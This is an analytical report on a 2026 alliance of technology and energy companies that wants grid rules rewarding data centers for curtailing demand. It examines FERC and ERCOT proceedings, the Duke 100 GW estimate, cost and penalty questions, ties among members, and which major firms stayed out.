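Generate Capital, a San Francisco investment company, finances and owns energy projects such as solar farms, batteries and biogas plants. In September 2025 it agreed to lend up to $100 million to Soluna, which builds data centers next to wind and solar farms that can't always sell all their power. The power supply to those data centers varies, so Generate has some experience judging whether a company can repay a loan when its data centers must adjust their computing to the power available.

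A lender needs to know what a project will earn. A battery that works for 40 hours a year earns little from selling electricity, and most of its value comes from letting the data center connect to the grid earlier. If the utility can go back on that connection, or hasn't decided how many hours it will ask the data center to cut its power use, the lender has to assume the worst and charge more for the loan. Settling the obligations before the facility connects, as the alliance's first principle proposes, would make such a battery easier to finance. Generate could then lend to the data center's owner, or own the battery itself and collect a monthly fee.

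### ClearPath: the policy nonprofit

Jay Faison, a North Carolina businessman, founded ClearPath to build conservative support for clean energy. It sells no equipment or software, and it works mostly with Republicans in Washington. It supported the ADVANCE Act of 2024, a bipartisan law that required the US nuclear regulator to speed up its licensing.

That kind of experience could help an alliance of technology companies. Sivaram writes that the alliance will press its case in state capitals and in Washington. Much of the work now is settling detailed rules. He notes that in June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission told the six regional operators under its authority to offer quicker connections to big customers that accept limits on their demand. Each operator must write rules on notice, penalties and the length of cuts to carry this out. The Texas grid operator, which the commission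 doesn't oversee in the same way, was finalizing its own rules for data centers in September.

ClearPath can bring research and contacts to these discussions, and a nonprofit may get a more patient hearing than a company asking for a faster connection for itself. ClearPath's aims only partly match the alliance's. It exists to promote clean energy, which it defines to include gas plants that capture their carbon, while the alliance's principles don't favor clean sources of flexibility over gas or diesel.

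### PassKey

PassKey's business is unclear. Stan's list is alphabetical, so PassKey's place between GridUnity and Splight doesn't indicate what it does. A passkey is a way of logging in without a password, so the company could verify identities or data. That would suit an alliance that wants verifiable promises, but this is only a guess based on the name.

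## What does membership commit a company to, and who would gain from the rules the members want?

Joining the alliance does not appear to commit PassKey, or any other member, to using less electricity. Neither Parker nor Harder mentions dues, votes, board seats or a promise to cut demand. The alliance probably has a board and charges dues, as trade groups normally do.

Nexithon Technologies' commentary on the launch goes much further, describing ride-through, curtailment and contingency response as obligations "that every member agrees to accept before it is allowed to connect". Parker's wording doesn't support this. The principle in his post calls for "defining" those obligations before a facility connects. It applies to any facility, whoever owns it, and leaves open what the obligations should be. Parker may have added to the confusion by saying that the alliance "is setting clear rules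 for facilities", as if the rules already existed. A trade group can draft model rules, but only a utility, a grid operator or a regulator can make them a condition of connecting.

A pledge to cut demand would also make little sense for most of the 21 members. ClearPath, Splight and Generate Capital, for example, have no data centers waiting for power. Deutscher (2026) says in *Nvidia, Google and Emerald AI launch flexible data center consortium* that the alliance will develop best practices and then encourage data center builders to adopt them, which implies that adoption is voluntary.

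A data center would make its binding promise in a contract with its utility. Sivaram asks governments to offer faster and larger connections to data centers "that commit to flexibility", and an owner could make that commitment without joining the alliance. Google signed its five utility contracts before the alliance existed. A member could also build a data center that never cuts its demand. Since outsiders would get the same faster connections, the main benefit of membership is probably a say in how regulators write the rules.

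### The federal orders of June 2026

Many of those rules depend on the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). In October 2025 the Secretary of Energy directed FERC to consider a national approach to connecting large customers to the grid, according to Nexithon Technologies. On 18 June 2026 the commission issued separate orders to the six regional grid operators it oversees: PJM, MISO in the Midwest and parts of the South, SPP on the Great Plains, and the operators in California, New York and New England.

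These were orders to "show cause". FERC took the preliminary view that the operators' existing rules might be unjust and unreasonable, the legal test in the Federal Power Act, and gave each operator 60 days to defend its rules or propose new ones. Harder writes that the operators had to examine new options. That is closer than Sivaram's statement that FERC directed them to make room for flexible customers, which makes the outcome sound more settled than it was.

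An operator could have replied that its rules were fine, but that would have been risky. Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators failed to act. "I say this not as a threat, but as a statement of duty," he said (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*). The engineer Shalin Savalia expected the orders to favor customers who arrive ready to cut their demand (Savalia, 2026, *What data center developers need to know about FERC's large load directives*).

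The 60 days ended on 17 August, but an operator could ask for a pause of up to 90 days to work out a proposal with the affected companies. Ninety days from 17 August is Sunday, 15 November, which would explain why the main proposals arrived around then. Five operators had filed by 19 November, according to *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026).

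PJM proposed to study new large customers and new power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). A joint study can help because a power plant near a data center may remove the need for an upgrade that the data center would require on its own. Other operators focused on flexible demand, customers that bring their own capacity, and greater cost transparency. FERC had placed some emphasis on cost transparency, and its public participation office published an explainer, *Cost Transparency and Customer Protection Initiatives*.

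The alliance may only partly welcome these replies. A quicker study for everyone makes a special route for flexible customers less valuable, although a flexible customer could still avoid waiting for construction. The alliance also wants a single set of requirements, but if each region adopts its own plan, a company that builds in several regions will still face several sets.

Nexithon Technologies reports that other parties have 30 days to respond to an operator's filing, which would put the deadline for the mid-November proposals in mid-December. On launch day, neither Parker nor Harder named a case in which the alliance had already filed comments.

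### Voluntary and compulsory cuts

FERC has treated two plans for curtailing large customers quite differently. In June it approved an SPP service that aims to connect data centers and other large customers quickly if they let SPP cut their service when the grid is strained (Howland 2026, *FERC approves SPP non-firm, large-load transmission service*). This is very close to what the alliance wants, and FERC approved it more than three months before the alliance launched.

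In October, however, FERC rejected most of an earlier PJM plan to curtail large customers that had not arranged matching new generation. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that FERC said such curtailment intruded on the states' jurisdiction and appeared to be discriminatory. Federal law puts FERC in charge of transmission and wholesale markets, while the states regulate retail service, and a federal rule about which retail customers lose power is close to the boundary between the two. SPP's service is probably easier to defend legally because customers choose to sign up for it.

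The alliance's proposals look more like SPP's service than PJM's plan. Constellation may also have welcomed the PJM plan's failure, because the plan favored data centers with new generation over those supplied by existing plants.

But the October ruling also slows the alliance's work, because it leaves more decisions to individual states. Congress could speed this up. Nexithon Technologies reports that the House passed a bill on 17 September encouraging states to write special tariffs for large customers, and that a Senate bill followed the next day with an 18-month deadline and a 100 MW threshold.

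### Texas and its controllable loads

FERC's orders do not cover ERCOT. A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, already requires most new customers of 75 MW or more to accept disconnection in a grid emergency, so the argument there is about what a data center should get for offering more than the legal minimum.

ERCOT has a category for this called a controllable load. Its dispatch system balances supply and demand about every five minutes, and it can send instructions to a controllable load much as it does to a power plant. The owner tells ERCOT the price above which it would rather use less power. If a 300 MW data center offers to give up 100 MW at $1,000 per megawatt-hour, the system can lower the data center's demand by up to 100 MW when power costs more than that. ERCOT therefore knows in advance how much demand it can remove and where.

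Sivaram wrote in September that ERCOT was finalizing rules to let controllable data centers connect sooner. Emerald AI's software was fast enough in London to follow a five-minute instruction, but following small instructions all day is different from making a few large cuts a year. Nexithon Technologies also reports that on 25 September Texas tightened what was in effect a pause on new data center connections. Data centers would gain little from the faster route while that pause keeps them from using it.

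### Where the 100 GW figure comes from

The members have worded their best-known figure differently over the year. In March, Blum described "up to 100 gigawatts" of extra capacity as a longer-term goal. By August, Emerald AI was claiming more than 100 GW, according to Dina. On launch day, Sivaram said the existing grid had room for 100 GW if data centers were "just moderately flexible" in the worst hours of the year.

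The source is *Rethinking Load Growth*, which Norris and colleagues published at Duke University in February 2025. Their method was fairly simple:

1. They collected hourly electricity demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 areas, which together cover about 95% of US peak demand.
2. They took each area's highest demand on record, in summer and in winter, as the most its grid could supply in that season.
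3. They added a new customer with constant demand, and cut it back in every hour when the total would have passed the limit.
4. They made the customer larger until the cuts reached a chosen share of its yearly energy use.

| Share of yearly energy the new customers lose | New demand the grid can take | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
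| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |

The 100 GW figure is almost certainly the 98 GW in the middle row. That row matches Nvidia's description of 25% cuts for less than 200 hours a year. The 25% follows from the table, because losing 0.5% of a year's energy is equivalent to about 44 hours of complete shutdown, or an average cut of 25% over 177 hours.

An average cut of 25% is not enough, though. When an area reaches its record demand, the method leaves no room for the new customer, which has to switch off completely. If every data center could cut only 25%, 98 GW of them would still add about 74 GW of demand in such an hour. "Moderately flexible" describes the average hour of curtailment but not the worst ones, which agrees with Johnson and colleagues' findings.

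The estimate may be too low, because grid operators keep reserves above the expected peak and might let a data center use some of them. It may also be too high, because Norris and colleagues did not model the power lines inside each area. They offered the result as a first estimate of spare capacity, and it is more useful for that purpose than as a forecast of what will connect.

Nexithon Technologies compares the 100 GW with about 76 GW, which it credits to a 2025 Goldman Sachs study. But 76 GW is the Duke result for a 0.25% loss of energy, and Goldman Sachs most likely repeated it rather than reaching the same number independently. The two figures come from different rows of the same table, so neither confirms the other.

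### Why another estimate is only 1 to 2% of the peak

Nexithon Technologies also cites work from the same Duke institute estimating that flexible data centers would realistically cut the system's peak demand by 1–2%, which might lower electricity rates by 0.5–2.8%. Nexithon uses this estimate to dismiss the 100 GW figure as a slogan.

That comparison is unfair because the percentages measure a cut in demand, while the 100 GW is the size of the new customers. US demand peaks at roughly 760 GW, so 1–2% is about 8 to 15 GW. If the grid already serves 60 GW of data centers and each cuts its demand by a quarter at the peak, the peak falls by 15 GW, or 2%. That figure doesn't directly measure how many more data centers could connect.

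However, the smaller estimate makes the larger one harder to believe. To add 98 GW without raising any area's record peak, the data centers would have to be able to cut all of that added demand, though not everywhere at once, because areas peak at different times. A realistic national cut of 8 to 15 GW would fall well short. Batteries, generators or other customers would have to cover most of the difference, and all of those cost more than pausing a training run.

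### Who should pay for upgrades

Every member gains if more data centers connect sooner, but their interests differ on the details. The disagreements below are inferences from their businesses, since no member seems to have argued with another in public.

Harder cites a poll in which 79% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans wanted data center developers to pay for the grid upgrades they need. Anthropic has promised to do that for its own sites. The alliance's fourth principle is less favorable to other customers because it would count a facility's benefits as well as its costs.

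Suppose a data center needs an $80 million upgrade, and its flexibility saves the utility from building $30 million of equipment elsewhere. Under Anthropic's promise, the data center pays the full $80 million and other customers keep the $30 million saving. Under the fourth principle, the data center could ask to pay only $50 million. Other customers would then be no better or worse off than before it arrived. A regulator could defend either result, and Google and Anthropic might recommend different ones.

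Utilities also worry that a customer may never arrive. Nexithon Technologies describes a September contract dispute in which a FERC commissioner pointed out that a $1 letter of credit backed a large connection agreement. A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay if the customer doesn't. If a utility builds a $50 million substation for a data center that never opens, and holds a guarantee of $1, it will try to recover the rest from its other customers. National Grid therefore has good reason to want large guarantees. Google could easily provide them, but a developer like Verrus, which has to raise the money first, would find it harder.

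Nexithon Technologies goes too far when it says that households pay by default under every regional operator's rules. In National Grid's New York territory, for example, large customers already have to contribute to construction costs.

### How large the penalties should be

A promise to cut demand is only worth something if breaking it costs more than keeping it. Nvidia's estimate of more than $20 billion of investment per gigawatt gives an idea of the amounts. If the owner writes that off evenly over five years, each megawatt-hour of idle computing wastes about $460 of equipment:

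$20 billion ÷ 5 years ÷ 8,760 hours ÷ 1,000 MW ≈ $457

Some of the investment is in buildings, which last longer than five years, but the owner may also lose sales while the chips are idle. A penalty of $200 per megawatt-hour would be too low, because the owner would save money by ignoring the utility and paying the fine. At $2,000, a data center that fell 100 MW short for four hours would owe $800,000, which is probably enough to change its behavior in most cases. The utility could also insist on a switch that disconnects the site, rather than rely on the fine.

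National Grid would presumably want heavy penalties, because its other customers suffer if a data center keeps running when the utility asks it to cut back. Google and Anthropic would prefer lighter penalties, or a few excused failures each year. Where Anthropic is a tenant, the lease would also have to specify who pays the penalty if the owner relays the utility's request but Anthropic's jobs keep running.

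It's harder to say which rules would benefit Emerald AI. Strict measurement gives data centers a reason to buy its software. But if the penalties are very large, a cautious owner may rely on a battery instead of adjusting the computing load, which would benefit Fluence more than Emerald AI.

### Whether on-site gas should count

Parker includes "paired generation" among the ways to be flexible, and the principles place no limit on gas. Anthropic has bought 1.7 GW of gas generators, but several members would rather data centers use the grid. Nvidia's Marc Spieler told Blum that the goal was to connect as much as possible to the grid and avoid going "behind the meter", and Sivaram argues that off-grid campuses make AI more expensive.

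Constellation and NRG own gas plants that sell to the grid, so they lose some sales when a data center runs its own engines. A cap on the hours a flexible data center could run its generators would help Fluence and RWE, which both have battery businesses, and hurt anyone who had already bought gas engines. The alliance is neutral, which leaves the decision on a cap to states and air-quality regulators.

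### Would faster connections just mean more demand?

One objection is that flexibility limits peak demand but not total electricity use. If 98 GW of data centers ran constantly except for a 0.5% cut in their energy use, they would use about 850 terawatt-hours a year, roughly a fifth of current US electricity use. Power plants would burn more fuel to supply them, and electricity prices outside peak hours would tend to rise.

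Parker replies that getting more out of existing infrastructure "reduces environmental impacts per watt". That may be true, but emissions can still rise if power use grows faster than the impact per watt falls.

Sivaram's reply is mainly about bills and relies on the Brattle Group's estimate that rates fall 3.4% for each 10% increase in use of the grid. A 3.4% fall would save $58 a year for a household that uses 10 megawatt-hours and pays $1,700. A rise of about $6 per megawatt-hour in the price of power would cancel that saving, unless Brattle's estimate already allows for such a rise. Constellation's shareholders would gain from the higher price. Sivaram's argument is therefore stronger for the cost of wires than for the cost of electricity.

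Sivaram also doubts that refusing grid connections would make the demand go away, because developers who can't get one are already building their own power supplies. If their campuses would open anyway, connecting them to the grid adds little to total demand and brings in customers who help pay for the grid. The objection is much stronger if many of them would never open without a connection. Nobody knows what share would, and he offers no estimate.

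The benefit to other customers may also be temporary, because a data center that switches to firm service once the upgrades are finished only delays the cost of a larger grid. A regulator that wants lasting savings would have to offer the faster connection only to customers who stay flexible.

### Investments between members

Several members own shares in others, and Emerald AI is at the center of these ties. It has raised money in at least four rounds:

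| Date | Amount | Investors with links to the alliance |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $24.5 million | Nvidia, and two Google executives, Jeff Dean and Kate Brandt |
| October 2025 | $18 million | The lead investors, Radical Ventures and Lowercarbon Capital, are not members |
| March 2026 | $25 million | Nvidia |
| August 2026 | $150 million | Nvidia and RWE |

The first two amounts come from Axios' *Nvidia-backed Emerald AI raising $25M to cut data center energy demand*, which also lists Dean, Google's chief scientist, as a backer. Emerald AI named Brandt, Google's chief sustainability officer, as a backer in its own announcement. Both seem to have invested as individuals, so their investments are not evidence that Google owns a stake. Mercom India's *Emerald AI Raises $150 Million Series A Funding at $1.05 Billion Valuation* lists many investors in the August round, including Nvidia and RWE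 but not Google.

The four rounds total $217.5 million, slightly less than the over $220 million Dina reports, so there may have been another small investment. Counting National Grid, at least three members have a stake in Emerald AI. Axios reported a valuation of roughly $250 million for the March round, and the August round valued the company at $1.05 billion, so the members' shares are now worth much more on paper. Dina also reports that 12 Fortune Global 500 companies now hold stakes and sit on Emerald AI's strategic advisory board.

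The largest investments involve Anthropic. Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in it. Google has invested billions of dollars, and court documents that became public in March 2025 put its stake at 14%, without voting rights or a board seat. That percentage has probably changed since, because Anthropic has raised much more money. Both founders of the alliance also sell computing or chips that Anthropic uses, so a faster grid connection for Anthropic could benefit them as investors and as suppliers.

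AES kept a large stake in Fluence after the battery company listed its shares in 2021. If AES still held that stake when its new owners took over in December 2026, they now have a financial interest in how many batteries flexible data centers buy.

Because of these ties, one member's praise for another's product is weak evidence. They don't make the case for flexibility wrong, though, and the Duke study came from a university. National Grid is in the most delicate position because, as a utility, it may one day have to decide whether a data center running Emerald AI's software has delivered the flexibility it promised. A performance-based rule would help by requiring National Grid to judge a Fluence battery and a computing job paused under Conductor by the same measurement at the meter.

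## Which major players were absent, and what is known about why?

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Oracle and CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, were all absent from the launch list. So were the data center landlords Digital Realty and Equinix, the utilities Dominion, Duke, Southern and AEP, and the power producers NextEra and Vistra. No regional grid operator or consumer group joined. None of these organizations appears to have said publicly why it did not join or whether it was invited. Many had already worked on flexible data centers, some of them with Emerald AI, so their absence is not good evidence that they oppose the alliance.

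There also appear to be no public reports of a new member between the launch and early December 2026. Nexithon Technologies still referred to 18 members on 4 October. But on launch day Parker invited other organizations to join, and a company could have done so since without announcing it.

### How large the absent companies are

Of the four US technology companies that spend the most on data centers, only Google joined. In February 2026 Amazon told investors to expect about $200 billion of capital spending that year, much of it on data centers. Google's parent company, Alphabet, planned $175–185 billion, and Meta $115–135 billion. Microsoft had just spent $37.5 billion in three months. On those figures, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were together spending more than twice as much as Google.

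The absent AI specialists are smaller but still large users of power. OpenAI put its computing capacity at about 1.9 GW in 2025, and CoreWeave had about 3 GW of power under contract at the end of that year. US data centers of all kinds drew about 64.4 GW from the grid in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020 (Testa, 2026, *Discussing data centers' grid impacts with Amazon Web Services*). The 1 GW that Google has agreed to make flexible is about 1.6% of that 64.4 GW.

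The table compares the other absent companies with the largest member of the same type. All sizes are approximate.

| Type | Absent company | Size | Largest member of that type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center landlord | Digital Realty | 300 data centers worldwide | Verrus, a new developer |
| Data center landlord | Equinix | 270 data centers worldwide | Verrus |
| Utility | Duke Energy | 8.6 million electricity customers | National Grid, 3 million in the US |
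| Utility | AEP | 5.6 million electricity customers | National Grid |
| Utility | Southern Company | 4.5 million electricity customers | National Grid |
| Utility | Dominion Energy | 3.6 million electricity customers | National Grid |
| Power producer | NextEra Energy | 70 GW, including its Florida utility's plants | Constellation, 55 GW |
| Power producer | Vistra | 40 GW | Constellation |

The alliance is much stronger among power producers than among utilities or landlords. The four absent utilities in the table serve about 22 million customers, more than five times as many as the members' utilities, and cover much of the Southeast and Midwest, where developers want to build.

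### Companies that worked with Emerald AI but did not join

NVIDIA's *Emerald AI Showcases How Grid-Flexible AI Factories Unlock Latent Capacity* names seven partners in Emerald AI's work: Oracle, Digital Realty, PJM, EPRI, the cloud company Nebius, and the Arizona utilities Salt River Project and Arizona Public Service. None of the seven was on the launch list.

Oracle had supplied the computers for the Phoenix trial and for later ones in Virginia and Illinois. EPRI's *Flexible Data Center Design* (2026), a set of slides for a PJM task force, describes another trial in Chicago in the autumn of 2025. Oracle, PJM, Constellation, Nvidia and Emerald AI took part, along with ComEd, Exelon's Chicago utility. EPRI also lists Dominion as a partner in the test that moved computing from Virginia to Illinois, and Dominion and Oracle as partners at the Aurora site.

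Digital Realty is building Aurora, a 96 MW data center. The company's chief technology officer, Chris Sharp, called the project "a valuable opportunity to explore" flexible power management, according to S&P Global (2025). His wording is fairly cautious, and Aurora is one site for a company with about 300 data centers. Digital Realty can test the idea there, see what its tenants think, and decide later whether it wants flexibility to become part of the normal connection process.

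An organization also makes a much smaller public commitment by taking part in a trial than by joining an advocacy group. EPRI can report that a cluster cut its power by 25% without taking a position on who should pay for a substation. The alliance takes positions on such questions, and its members are publicly associated with them.

### The March 2026 partnership

Six energy companies agreed in March 2026 to work with Nvidia and Emerald AI on data centers that can support the grid. The plan covers sites that start up on their own generators and batteries and sites that connect to the grid from the start. The companies would evaluate suitable designs and look for projects. Nvidia's announcement includes no joint investment, contract or opening date for any project.

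AES and Constellation later joined the alliance. The other four did not:

- **Invenergy**, a private company that develops wind, solar and gas plants
- **NextEra Energy**, which builds and owns power plants across the country and also owns Florida's largest utility
- **Nscale Energy & Power**, the energy business of the AI cloud company Nscale
- **Vistra**, a power producer with a large retail business in Texas

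Their public statements don't explain the split. Vistra's chief executive, Jim Burke, said that peak demand occurs during very few hours of the year and that flexible data centers were a faster solution. Joe Dominguez of Constellation said nearly the same thing, and Invenergy's Michael Polsky also praised flexible operation. John Ketchum of NextEra put more weight on the need for new power plants, though he too wanted data centers that fit into the grid quickly and cheaply.

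Nscale is a more unusual case because it plans 2 GW of generation at its Monarch campus in West Virginia, growing to 8 GW. It says the campus will send power to the grid on the highest-demand days. A campus with that much generation can open without waiting for a full grid connection. It still needs a connection to sell power, but rules for exporting electricity matter more to it than rules for cutting demand.

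### What the absent AI companies do instead

#### Amazon

EnergyTech's *Cloud in Front of the Meter* reports that Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, remains committed to working with utilities even as other developers move toward on-site power.

Amazon's agreement with the utility NIPSCO in northern Indiana shows how a large company can help the grid without pausing any computing. Amazon is investing in 3 GW of electrical capacity there, of which 2.4 GW will serve its data centers and 600 MW is for grid reliability, according to POWER Magazine. If the extra plants run when the system is short of power, the 600 MW helps as much as a 25% cut in the data centers' demand, the same percentage as in the Phoenix trial.

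Building 600 MW of spare capacity would add about 2.5% to the cost of 2.4 GW of AI data centers. The capacity would cost $1.2 billion at an assumed $2,000 per kilowatt, and the data centers would cost at least $48 billion by Nvidia's estimate of more than $20 billion of investment per gigawatt. A company with Amazon's budget might well pay the extra 2.5% to avoid interrupting customers. However, NIPSCO would still have to wait for the plants, and the alliance hopes flexibility will bring faster access to power.

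Amazon also has agreements covering more than 40 GW of existing and planned clean energy, about a quarter of the large-scale capacity linked to the biggest cloud companies, according to S&P Global's *Amazon delivers on green commitments, but emissions rise amid the AI boom* (2026). These agreements help much less with peak demand than their size suggests, because demand can peak before dawn on a freezing morning, when Amazon's solar farms produce nothing.

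#### Microsoft

Microsoft has focused on cost. According to POWER Magazine's *Data Center Power Direct* (2026), it promised early in 2026 to pay the full cost of electricity service for its data centers, the first such comprehensive promise by a major cloud company. Industrial Info's *Microsoft Plans to Pay More for Data Centers' Power* reports that Microsoft would ask utilities to charge it higher prices, and that local opposition was a major reason.

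Paying more addresses the complaint about household bills but doesn't shorten the wait for a transformer. Microsoft is also adding supply through the solar company Qcells. ESG Dive reports that the two companies expanded their partnership in August 2026, and that Qcells will build capacity to serve either Microsoft or the utilities near Microsoft's new data centers.

According to Blum, a book Sivaram wrote eight years earlier described how Microsoft moved computing between sites to follow clean energy. So Microsoft was also trying one of the alliance's methods well before Emerald AI existed.

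#### Meta

Meta has given more public support to flexibility than any other absent AI company. It helped found EPRI's DCFlex program in 2024, and EPRI's *About DCFlex* quotes Bryce Dalley, Meta's director of commercial energy supply, calling the program critical to cooperation across the industry. Meta should be able to pause computing more easily than Amazon because it uses most of its data centers for its own services and models.

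Meta has been buying and building power. POWER Magazine reports that it has deals with Vistra and the reactor developers Oklo and TerraPower for up to 6.6 GW of nuclear power. Ohio regulators have also approved a 200 MW gas plant for Meta on the customer's side of the meter, according to EPRI. As with Anthropic's generators, the plant makes the data center flexible only if the site also has a grid connection.

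#### OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and CoreWeave

OpenAI, like Anthropic, depends on other companies for most of its data centers. Oracle and the developer Related Digital are building one for it in Saline Township, Michigan, with a planned demand of about 1.4 GW. The agreement with the local utility, DTE Energy, includes nearly 1.4 GW of batteries. Until their charge runs out, the batteries could offset almost all of the site's demand, far more than software achieved in the published Emerald AI trials. OpenAI and Oracle did not need the alliance to arrange this.

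xAI has gone furthest toward supplying itself. It started its first Memphis data center in 2024 with gas turbines that it brought to the site, because the local utility could not yet deliver all the power it wanted. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, now rents computing to Anthropic, so one of the alliance's best-known members is a customer of one of the most prominent companies outside it.

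CoreWeave did not join the alliance, even though Nvidia sells it chips and owns shares in it. CoreWeave rents its computers to companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI, so, like Anthropic's suppliers, it would need its customers to say which jobs can wait.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI have all signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge. ESG Dive describes it as a commitment to "build, bring or buy" new supply for their data centers. The pledge addresses the shortage by adding power plants, while the alliance aims to use the existing grid more fully. A company can do both, since Google signed the pledge and helped found the alliance.

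### Other groups working on data center power

#### EPRI's DCFlex

DCFlex is the closest to the alliance in subject and has a much broader membership. Utility Dive named 15 founding members when EPRI announced DCFlex in October 2024. Of those, Google, Nvidia, Constellation and NRG later joined the alliance, while the other 11, including Meta, Duke, Southern, Vistra, PJM and ERCOT, did not.

The program had grown to 45 members about a year later, according to Energy Central's *Unlocking AI Potential with Data Center Flexibility*. Latitude Media's *EPRI takes its data center flexibility project global* reported that Microsoft and Dominion were among the additions.

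DCFlex runs trials and develops technical methods. In March 2026 it introduced Flex MOSAIC, a voluntary system for describing how flexible a data center is. EPRI's slides set out five classes:

| Class | Notice before a cut | Length of a cut | Use over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One day | Up to 5 hours | About 1% |
| B | One day | Up to 5 hours | 5% or more |
| C | One day | 24 hours or more | Under 10% |
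| D | A little over 5 minutes | Under 2 hours | Over 8% |
| E | A little over 5 minutes | 24 hours or more | Over 30% |

The last column appears to show the share of the year's hours in which a data center may have to cut its demand. If so, Class A covers about 88 hours a year. The hypothetical data center that cut its demand for 40 hours would fit Class A, as long as no single cut lasted more than five hours. The classes in the slides don't specify the size of the cut, so the owner and the utility would still have to agree on how many megawatts to cut.

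This closely matches the alliance's second principle, which calls for common technical requirements and measurements. It also had wider backing before the alliance launched. EPRI (2026) named 34 initial participants, including Meta, Southern, Exelon, Entergy, and the grid operators of California, the Midwest and the Great Plains. Of these, only Google, Nvidia and Constellation were also members of the alliance at launch.

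EPRI could define the classes while the alliance persuades regulators to reward them. But Parker's launch post doesn't mention EPRI's system, so it isn't clear whether the alliance plans to adopt it or write its own. A second standard would undercut the alliance's argument for a single set of requirements.

#### Utilize

Google and Tesla helped launch Utilize in March 2026. Fortune (2026) lists the other members as Verrus, the air conditioning maker Carrier, the electrical panel company Span, and the energy companies Renew Home and Sparkfund. Utilize wants all kinds of customers, including homes, to make better use of the existing grid. According to Axios' *Google, Tesla, others tackle energy affordability* (2026), the group planned to work with state lawmakers, regulators and utilities, and promised research from the Brattle Group showing that consumers could save up to $180 billion over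 a decade.

Google and Verrus later joined the alliance. Utilize makes a similar argument about spare capacity but starts from household bills, which may be easier to explain to a state legislator than data center connections.

#### The Data Centre Power Coalition

This coalition of suppliers started in July 2026 with 12 founding members. DataCenterNews reports that the Sijbrandij Foundation launched it to bring together companies in on-site power, flexible demand and faster grid connections, which developers often have to arrange separately. Emerald AI and Voltus belong to both the coalition and the alliance. GridCARE, whose software National Grid uses to look for spare capacity, belongs to the coalition but not the alliance.

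#### The Data Center Coalition

The Data Center Coalition is an older and much larger trade group than the alliance. Its members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Digital Realty and Equinix, and it deals with taxes and local permits as well as electricity. In 2025 it opposed PJM's proposal to make some new large customers accept curtailment, and argued for voluntary programs instead. That is compatible with the alliance's aim of rewarding data centers that choose to be flexible. Coalition members may feel they already have a lobbyist on the subject.

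### Possible reasons for staying out

No absent organization seems to have explained its absence, so the table separates public information from guesses. In every row, the connection to the alliance is an inference.

| Possible reason | Where it might apply | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Membership of another group | Meta, Microsoft, Vistra, Duke, Southern | Reported: they take part in DCFlex |
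| Preference for private deals or their own supply | Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, xAI | Stated by the companies or reported: the deals and plants |
| Reluctance to interrupt computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Equinix | Stated only by Google, about its own services |
| Waiting for others to win the rules | Any large developer | Nothing |
| Rivalry with a founder | Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI | Reported: they compete with Google |
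| Need to stay neutral | Regional grid operators, EPRI | Federal rules require operators to be independent |
| No invitation, or no decision in time | Any of them | Nothing |

Membership in another group is by itself a weak explanation for a company's absence, since Google belongs to DCFlex, Utilize and the Data Center Coalition as well as the alliance. Companies of this size can easily afford several memberships, and the groups do different work.

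Private deals are a more convincing explanation, especially for Amazon's absence. A company that can negotiate directly with NIPSCO gets terms that suit its own data centers, and may see little benefit in helping smaller rivals get the same treatment. But Google had already signed contracts for 1 GW of flexible demand six months before the launch, as Terrell announced, and it still wanted common rules. One of those contracts is with Indiana Michigan Power, which AEP owns, so AEP can gain experience with a flexible data center without joining the alliance.

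Reluctance to pause computing is real, but it explains little about the absences. ITPro's *Google says it will pause AI data centers to help overloaded grids* reports that Google admits some services can't stop. Cloud companies also have customers who pay for constant service. Equinix, for instance, rents space to thousands of companies that run their own equipment. It can't slow their computers down, so it would have to rely on batteries or generators.

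Amazon and Microsoft already sell computing capacity that they can interrupt. Amazon's discounted "spot" service gives customers two minutes' warning before it takes the machines back, and Microsoft's equivalent gives as little as 30 seconds. Both companies could reduce their electricity demand by interrupting these services, but only to the extent that customers use them.

Rapid growth also doesn't explain which companies joined. Construction Dive reports that in the year to the first quarter of 2026, Amazon's cloud business grew 28%, Microsoft's 40% and Google's 63%. If a shortage of computing capacity made companies unwilling to join, Google should have been the most reluctant of the three, but it joined.

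A large developer could also wait, since the rules would cover non-members too. Amazon could let Google and Nvidia spend the time and money, then apply for the faster connection itself. But it would risk letting the members write the details to suit their own equipment and business models, which would matter more to a company as large as Amazon than to a small developer.

Rivalry may partly explain these absences, since Google competes with Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing and with OpenAI in AI models. Anthropic also competes with Google but joined anyway; it buys computing from Google and has Google as an investor. OpenAI has no comparable reason to follow Google's lead.

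The founders may also have kept the first list short. Emerald AI's own investors include Eaton, GE Vernova, Siemens, Samsung and Salesforce, according to Blum, and none is a member. With Oracle, Digital Realty and four of the March partners also missing, the founders either approached only some of the companies they knew or got a fair number of refusals. A large company's lawyers can also take months to approve membership of a lobbying group, so some companies may have missed the launch without deciding against joining.

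#### The utilities

Neutrality can't be a complete barrier for a utility, because National Grid joined. A more likely reason, though still a guess, is that the biggest utilities have less to gain because they already have customers waiting. *Microsoft's Data Center in North Carolina to Be Powered by Duke* (Saul, Burger and Miller, 2026) reports that Duke Energy's data center contracts reached 4.5 GW after agreements with Microsoft and the developer Compass Datacenters. A utility in that position can set its own terms for flexible service and take them to its state regulator.

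The idea is also new to many planners. In Canary Media's *Google’s new plan to keep its data centers from stressing the grid*, Tyler Norris said that connecting large customers only if they agree to curtailment is not standard practice, and that utilities had never planned for demand this way. Some may prefer to wait for results from Aurora or Google's contracts before endorsing it for everyone.

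#### The grid operators

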